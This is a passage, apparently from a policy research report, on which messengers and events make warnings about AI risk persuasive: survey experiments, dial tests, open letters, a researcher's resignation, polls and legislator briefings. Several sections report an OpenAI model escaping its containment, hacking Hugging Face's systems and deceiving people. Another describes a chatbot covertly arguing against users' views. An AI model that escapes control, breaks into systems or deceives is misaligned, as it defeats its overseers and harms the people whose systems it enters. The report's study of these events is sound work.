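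This was a weak test of whether the source matters, however. The news version gave the same figures as the scientific version, so readers could reasonably assume that scientists were behind both. The subject was also energy use, not the possibility that AI could one day escape human control. A source may matter more when a claim is harder to check or believe.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. Over 89% of each labelled group believed the label.

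The arguments raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. People who thought the author was human moved about one point more than those who thought it was AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true difference could plausibly range from three points in favor of the human to one point in favor of the AI, so the experiment rules out a large effect of the label but not a modest one. Older participants were the exception, moving about three points less when the arguments were labeled as AI-written.

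None of the four policies was about AI safety. Gallegos and colleagues also chose subjects on which few people have firm views, which makes it easier to persuade people, whoever presents the argument.

These results probably conflict less than they seem to with the older research in which credible sources were more persuasive. The older studies compared sources that people believed with sources that they didn't, whereas Brodeur and colleagues compared two respectable sources, and Gallegos and colleagues called both of the authors they compared experts. A campaign may gain very little by replacing one credible messenger with another, but it could still gain a lot by replacing a distrusted one.

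### Messengers nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have tested the same warning about AI from a religious leader, a celebrity, a former official or a party leader. None appears to have compared a university researcher with a company CEO, or either with a former employee, although campaigners often quote all three. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues compared risks but not speakers.

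General surveys of confidence give only a rough idea of what such experiments might find, because people may trust a general to defend the country, or a pastor to give moral advice, without thinking that either knows much about AI. In October 2025, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's best interests, about the same as the 77% for scientists, and 56% had that much confidence in religious leaders, according to Pew Research Center (2026). On that measure, retired officers are an obvious choice of messenger.

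Good evidence about the influence of party figures comes from topics other than AI. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a proposal for a welfare programme and told them which party supported it. Students largely followed their own party, whether the programme was generous or strict, and denied that the party had influenced them. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope found that Republicans became more likely to support a policy, liberal or conservative, when told that Donald Trump supported it.

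Using a well-known politician as the messenger could therefore affect opinion about AI much more than choosing between a scientist and a journalist. But if voters come to see AI safety as one party's cause, the campaign may gain that party's supporters and lose the other's. It would also lose the rare advantage of a subject that worries both sides equally. Recruiting a politician from each party at the same time would reduce that danger, but this too is a guess until somebody tests it with AI.

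### The Engagious dial tests

The closest thing to a test of famous AI messengers comes from Engagious, a US research firm that uses dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, 2026. The focus groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

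The first-round script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies building AI, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This is a little surprising, since Republicans now think better of AI companies than Democrats do. Perhaps conservatives like what the companies build but discount their leaders' warnings, or perhaps liberals needed less persuading because they already believed in the risk.

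For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped from the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people who had dismissed future dangers as fearmongering now found them plausible.

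The story also reminded participants of films and television shows, including *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. Engagious had encouraged this by admitting in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The association, which speakers often try to avoid, may have helped here because the script raised the objection first and then answered it with a real event.

In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the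 government would enforce the rules competently.

Engagious also played participants a script in favour of rapid AI development, and they did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Engagious calls the script's arguments weak, so an AI company's own advertising might be more convincing.

The comparison between the executives and the incident is suggestive, but it has serious problems. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. It did not randomly assign people to a script. The rounds were two to three weeks apart, so participants could have seen other news about AI in between. Engagious also added the lines about science fiction to the second script and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. Either change could have made the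 second script more persuasive.

Even a perfect version of this test would reveal little about whether executives are bad messengers, because the first script gave a famous person's opinion and the second described an event. To test the messenger, Engagious would have needed to have Altman describe the incident to one group and a professor describe it to another. The tests fit better with the AI Impacts surveys, in which the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. People may find a reason to believe in a danger more persuasive than the fact that someone else believes in it.

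Randomized evidence also suggests that real events affect opinion. In experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), participants who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than a comparison group to support a complete stop to the development and use of AI. In the comparison group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported one. The experiments did not compare the effect of an incident with that of a warning from a well-known person, so they can't show which affects opinion more.

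### Chatbots as messengers

Many people now get their explanations of AI from an AI system, but survey results conflict on how much people trust these systems. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project in which 58% of people trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the Washington AI Network poll, however, 45% of Americans chose Congress over AI and 24% chose AI. The difference may come from how the questions were worded or from who answered. People in both surveys trusted doctors more than chatbots.

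Chatbots can still be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy by text message with either a person or an AI system. Several of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The table shows how many points, on a scale of 0 to 100, the human persuaders moved people compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how many more points the AI moved them.

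| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

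These participants had agreed to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 US voters a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, some people's version quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the study.

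The single open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet arguments moved it by one point, which could be due to chance. On a broader measure of opinion, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, and the quiet arguments had an effect of 0.034.

The effect was small partly because 40% of the people with the quietly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the chatbot influenced only the other 60%, its effect on them was still only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60), a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot made its arguments in passing, and even the people who saw them had only a few such conversations in eight weeks.

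No one in either study discussed the dangers of AI. A chatbot is an awkward messenger on that subject because the company that built it has a stake in the answer. If the results carry over, a chatbot could still explain loss of control to a curious voter more persuasively than most campaigners, and the campaigner's harder job would be getting that voter to ask.

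## What followed when scientists, celebrities and company insiders spoke out

Researchers who test messengers usually show a text to people who have agreed to read it. A public warning also reaches people who haven't agreed, and its critics can reply. Since 2023, five warnings about advanced AI have drawn particular attention.

| Warning | Who spoke | What it cost them | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
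| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI scientists and technology executives | Little | No leading company paused |
| One-sentence statement, May 2023 | AI scientists and heads of AI companies | Little, for most | Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety |
| Statement against superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists, celebrities, clergy, and politicians of left and right | Little | A US senator announced a bill to ban it the following year |
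| Employee letter, July 2026 | More than 1,100 staff of AI companies | Little, since two of the main employers endorsed it | Company heads called for a slowdown in September |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | One researcher | A job and a stake in Anthropic | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |

AI was already in the news before each of these warnings, so the last column gives the order of events and doesn't show what caused them.

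### Three statements, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Companies could refuse this specific request simply by continuing their work, and no leading company paused. Musk launched a new AI company within months.

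The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction, published that May, contained no specific demands, which made it easier to sign. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google a few weeks earlier to talk freely about the dangers. The statement was also easy to quote, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in her annual address in September. In November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged at a summit in Britain that AI could do catastrophic harm. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so governments might have met without the statement.

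In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Nobody seems to have measured whether such a politically mixed list kept the cause from becoming partisan.

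The clergy who signed included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. Pope Leo XIV has also spoken about AI and gave it as a reason for choosing his name. No published study seems to show how either man's words affected opinion about AI, but there is some evidence from climate change. In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), Li, Hilgard and colleagues studied American opinion around Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. People who had heard of it were more divided along political lines than people who hadn't, and conservative Catholics who had heard of it thought the pope less credible on the climate. A religious leader who contradicts an audience's politics may lose credibility without changing many minds.

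The evidence on books and films is just as thin. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller, but its sales don't show what readers thought before they bought it.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter from AI company employees, has 1,171 signatures. It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would pull ahead. The letter therefore asks the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for slowing everyone at once.

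Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the AI staff's letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their staff risked little by signing it. Meta's staff may have risked more, since Meta declined to comment (ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

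A letter with that many signatories can include only what all of them accept, and this one never mentions extinction. Some of the personal comments published with it are much blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. On the same day, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down. Policymakers in Washington therefore had a real incident to consider as well as a forecast, but the letter caused far less alarm than arose in September.

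### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post had more than 115 million views by the next evening, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with Coxon for Axios.

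Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him up. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

Message tests gave little reason to expect this reaction, since messages about extinction ranked last or nearly last in most of them. But those tests asked people which message would make them act, and a view on X may only mean that someone glanced at the post. The post also had features that test messages lack, including a named person, a resignation and a famous company. Nobody can tell from one case which of these mattered most.

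Coxon's account is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at "the lab", but Coxon split those years between OpenAI and Anthropic and spent only four months at Anthropic. Axios called him a whistleblower, yet he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He mainly revealed how worried insiders are, which the public could already have learned from the 2023 statement.

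A week later, Coxon was more specific in a question-and-answer session on X, according to 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider story. He said that Anthropic had largely started the latest race to build AI that improves itself, because its leaders thought such a race was inevitable. He also thought they were too suspicious of the Chinese and US governments to believe that negotiation could work. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moves too slowly, the wrong people will end up controlling the technology.

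### Why giving up equity may make a speaker more believable

AI companies usually give employees equity, a share of the company that becomes theirs only after they have worked there for a set time. Coxon told Mills that this takes six months at Anthropic and that he left two months before that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

The sacrifice matters because an insincere person would be less likely to make it. A listener can update like this:

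odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere person would resign ÷ chance that an insincere person would)

Suppose a listener thinks an alarmed employee is equally likely to be sincere or to be promoting the company. The listener guesses that one in ten sincere employees would quit before their equity vested, compared with one in a hundred insincere ones. If the employee then quits before vesting, the odds of sincerity rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. A suspicious listener who made the same guesses but started at 10% would reach only about 53%. The figures are invented, but they show why the same resignation can convince one person and leave another undecided.

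Older experimental evidence also suggests that people give extra weight to speakers who argue against their own interests. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when arguing for stronger courts than for weaker ones.

However, Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI. Those shares could gain value if alarming talk makes AI companies look powerful and attracts investors, or lose value if it leads to a government pause. A resignation followed by 115 million views can also bring speaking invitations and job offers, so he may have given up less than it seemed. Leaving early is evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but not that he is right, and four months is a short time to learn how a company works.

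In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) strongly objects to the lack of evidence. Jones complains that Coxon barely explained how AI would kill everyone, that Hubinger relied on AI improving itself without any evidence that it does, and that journalists repeated their round numbers without asking for more. The first complaint is fair to Coxon's original post, but in a later interview for WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026), Coxon named some routes, including biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, without much detail.

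The complaint about self-improvement is weaker. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That is still some way from AI that improves itself without people, but it is evidence that companies are moving in that direction.

### The response in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Solender describes several proposals:

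- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. Moran himself urged caution and said that AI needed to flourish.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
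- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of them on a bill about data centres. Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that senators were also divided. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical, and some feared the result would let the industry police itself.

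Some Democrats were also unmoved. A ranking member (the senior minority-party member of a committee) told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Though unpersuaded about extinction, this member supported the select committee because its staff could learn about AI and save the member's own staff the trouble.

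Coxon's post probably affected the timing more than the content of the proposals, several of which already existed. Axios was already covering Sanders' push for a ban on September 3, five days before the resignation. The summer's incidents had also prompted questions from senators, and an election was two months away. Many Democrats said they would act in 2027 if they won a majority. They won both houses in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

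### The company heads and the president

On Saturday, September 12, the heads of four rival AI companies endorsed a slowdown within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published a 3,800-word essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Berkowitz says Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

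Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He warns that rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet in as little as six months. Because he says "could", six months without a takeover won't prove him wrong, but listeners may remember the date. He also limits the slowdown he proposes, arguing that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

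Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting the agreement into practice was harder. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gave more detail, proposing principles for legislation that include risk assessments, outside audits, independent evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is severe, was frustrated by the essay's opening. His *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A company head who warns about AI can therefore lose credibility with listeners who are more worried, as well as with those who aren't worried at all.

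President Trump took the warnings as a political attack. He first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Monday, September 14, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and described the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as another hoax (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking panic, and grouped the fears with climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

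The president's tone later softened. At a summit with technology companies at the end of September, he argued that they should regulate themselves. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The White House has since announced that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments are voluntary, but they would be unnecessary if AI risk were a hoax. Neither the polls nor the president's statements show whether the warnings, the election or something else changed his tone.

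### Marketing and regulatory capture

Well before Coxon resigned, critics were accusing AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. In June, an expert at Trinity College Dublin called an Anthropic warning about AI escaping human control a "clever marketing trick" (Brennan, 2026, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*). Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the fullest case. It argues that insiders who say AI could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, and that the fantasy of extinction distracts people from damage AI is already doing. It also notes that the warnings haven't hurt business. Anthropic's stock market debut two months later, the largest on record according to the Associated Press, fits that observation.

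David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season manipulation. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may welcome strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

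Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related objection that applies even if executives are sincere. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf thinks this conflict of interest means it should not be the one to decide how fast the industry goes.

Coxon answered the marketing charge by saying his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the equity he lost supports his claim. Amodei lacks that evidence because he kept a stake in the company, but Bengio and Hinton have given similar warnings without a model to sell. Such warnings would also be risky marketing, because telling voters that a product might kill them encourages politicians like Sanders to ban it. Trump asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their own businesses. He meant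 this as a reason for suspicion, but it is just as good an argument that they are sincere.

Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture for studying the risks and advocating regulation. He would presumably answer Sacks' dare with the argument in the employees' letter that a company that slows down alone just falls behind. But a company seeking favourable rules would say the same. Outsiders can learn more from whether a company accepts constraints that could lose it money, such as an evaluator with the power to delay a profitable release. Altman did say that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though a company can have several reasons to delay a share sale.

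People can also be sincere while benefiting commercially, and their motives don't determine whether their claims are true. Anyone who doubts Altman's forecasts can still ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

### Polls before and after

Most of the best-known poll numbers from autumn 2026 have no suitable baseline, so they don't show whether the warnings changed public opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, but different pollsters asked the two questions, so the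 similarity is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Quinnipiac repeated one question. In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. People may not have connected a warning about extinction with their daily lives, or many may already have made up their minds about AI.

Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people in September and again on October 1 to 5 whether they viewed AI favourably. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that opinion of AI had improved. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* makes a longer comparison, between 2023 and September 2026.

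| Question and group | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View AI favourably, all Americans (Navigator Research) | 42%, September 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| View AI favourably, Republicans (Navigator Research) | 47%, September 2026 | 54%, October 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

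The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of AI also fell, from 51% to 45%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the warnings backfired. Among Republicans, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share was +17 points in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it was +10, −10 and +12. Opinion in both groups seems to have dipped in September, perhaps because of the alarming news, and then returned to about its earlier level. Some of the swing is probably chance, because groups like older men are a small part of a national sample.

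Between Navigator's two surveys, Trump also called the danger a hoax and then hosted company leaders at the White House, either of which could have reassured Republicans. A third of Americans told Navigator they were hearing an equal mix of positive and negative stories about AI. Favourability also doesn't measure fear of extinction, since a person can like using a chatbot and still worry about superintelligence.

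YouGov's comparison is more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. The two readings are three years apart, so most of that gap could have opened before Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a separate poll from September 18 to 21, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A year earlier, about 85% of each party had called AI at least somewhat risky. "Very serious" is a stricter test, so the two results don't prove that the parties moved apart that year.

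Americans largely agree on what they want AI companies to do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted US companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more support for slowing down than for stopping. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

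The company heads had called for a slowdown a few weeks earlier, but that is unlikely to explain the Quinnipiac result. In the same poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Three weeks after Amodei's essay, 83% told Navigator they weren't familiar with him.

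## Briefing legislators

A legislator who sees polls like these may want to act but not know what a law on AI could do. Campaigners, academics and think tanks offer to explain, usually in an email or a short meeting. Researchers have tested this kind of contact in field experiments, which are randomized studies of people in their real setting. Only one of the experiments described here was about AI.

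### Getting an office's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. A comparison group got an email that only described the think tank and linked to its website.

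The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the comparison email, and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the comparison email, about 13 would have responded to either of the other emails. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information.

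In a later summary, Schiff and Schiff report that emails about social and ethical harm did as well as emails about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices were more likely to respond in states that had not yet passed AI laws and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious. It doesn't show support for any policy. The experiment also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when an email about AI was still a novelty. Legislators now hear about AI often, so the same email might get fewer clicks today.

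### Changing a legislator's position

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether a short meeting could persuade legislators to publicly support a bill. He told Grossmann, host of the podcast *The Science of Politics*, that he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a Southern state legislature in 2015. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators. For each legislator, he picked four of the bills at random, handed over a one-page report on each and discussed them for about 15 minutes.

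For every 20 legislators Zelizer briefed on a bill, about one more cosponsored it. Two members often shared an office in this legislature, so he also measured whether briefing one member changed the office mate's position. This effect was about 60% as large as the direct effect. If every briefed legislator had one office mate, 20 briefings would produce about 1.6 extra cosponsors, one directly and 0.6 through office mates.

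Zelizer expects much less of this on contested or prominent issues, where legislators know more and have firmer views. Having cosponsors also doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. One of the bills would have helped students in military training keep their scholarships for longer. Few politicians would oppose that in public, but the bill would have cost money and didn't pass.

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, got much less encouraging results when people from outside the legislature did the lobbying. Between 2016 and 2018 they ran four experiments in two states with three lobbyists. In the first, a legislative staffer and a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues each met different legislators in person and gave them the same information. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet support for spending on higher education.

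| Who gave the information | How | Effect on public support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans' advocate | In person | None detected |
| Legislative staffer, with the same information | In person | About +4 percentage points |
| A college's lobbyist, first year | Email | None detected |
| The same lobbyist, second year | Email and post | None detected |
| President of a colleges' association | Email | None, since nobody in either group tweeted |

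The advocate knew the legislature well and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so lack of access can't explain his failure. Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than they trust outside advocates.

That is plausible, but the comparison involves only one staffer and one advocate, who may have differed in skill. The staffer also appears to have been Zelizer himself, since the paper says its staffer had given the previous year's briefings and Zelizer told Grossmann that he gave those. A researcher who designed the experiment might brief with unusual care.

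The lobbyists also arrived after most of the bills were written. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may matter more while legislators are still drafting. They cite a theory that predicts lobbying has little effect when legislators consider the lobbyist's aims extreme, which is a concern for anyone asking for a ban on superintelligence. They also cite an experiment in which lobbyists changed a legislator's position when they talked to staff over dinner, but not when they talked to staff in the capitol.

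### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

The best-documented attempt to brief legislators on extinction risk is ControlAI's British campaign, which began in September 2024. It was not an experiment, and nearly all the figures come from ControlAI or its allies. ControlAI's staff take each parliamentarian through the same steps.

The briefings start with messages to legislators the staff have never met. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls first looking for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to everyone worked better than expected, as long as the staff kept following up. Nobody got angry about the reminders, and a few people were grateful for them.

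The briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. They open by showing the parliamentarian the 2023 statement on extinction and its list of signatories. García Martínez avoids opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" because the listener asks how, and an unknown campaigner has little authority to answer. The staff wait until the parliamentarian has read the names before explaining that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, and describing experiments in which models deceived people.

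When parliamentarians suspect company heads of hype, García Martínez points to Hinton, Bengio and the employees who gave up equity. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly.

The briefer then asks the legislator to sign a statement of three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine but says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. The third asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

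Staffers and MPs who saw an early version of the text predicted that nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers who met García Martínez had signed it.

ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak in public and to use their powers in Parliament. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up practical steps earlier in briefings.

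By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 first briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to. Numbers then rose steadily to 40 or 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs. Coppock (2014) offers some experimental support for the idea that information spreads like this. It reanalysed an experiment in which New Mexico legislators changed their votes after receiving reports of their constituents' opinions. The estimated total effect was about twice as large when the analysis allowed for legislators sharing the reports. But García Martínez also thinks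 that fake sexual images and the speed of AI development made MPs more receptive, so the faster growth can't all be due to the campaign.

By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed in support of ControlAI's campaign, 93 of them at Westminster. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, reports that about 48.5% of the people ControlAI met signed after the meeting. This rate excludes people who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If all of them had been first meetings with people who had not yet signed, about 78 signatures would have followed a meeting and about 47 would have come some other way, such as by email. People who agree to a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic than those who don't, so ControlAI could not expect half of Parliament to sign.

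Signatories have since raised the issue in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza's post appeared.

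### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and put its recruitment speed "at or near the top". They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose all this, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

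Several of their comparisons are loose, since one campaign recruited local councillors and another collected pledges from voters. The table uses their figures for the three campaigns most like ControlAI's, and its rates are calculated from them.

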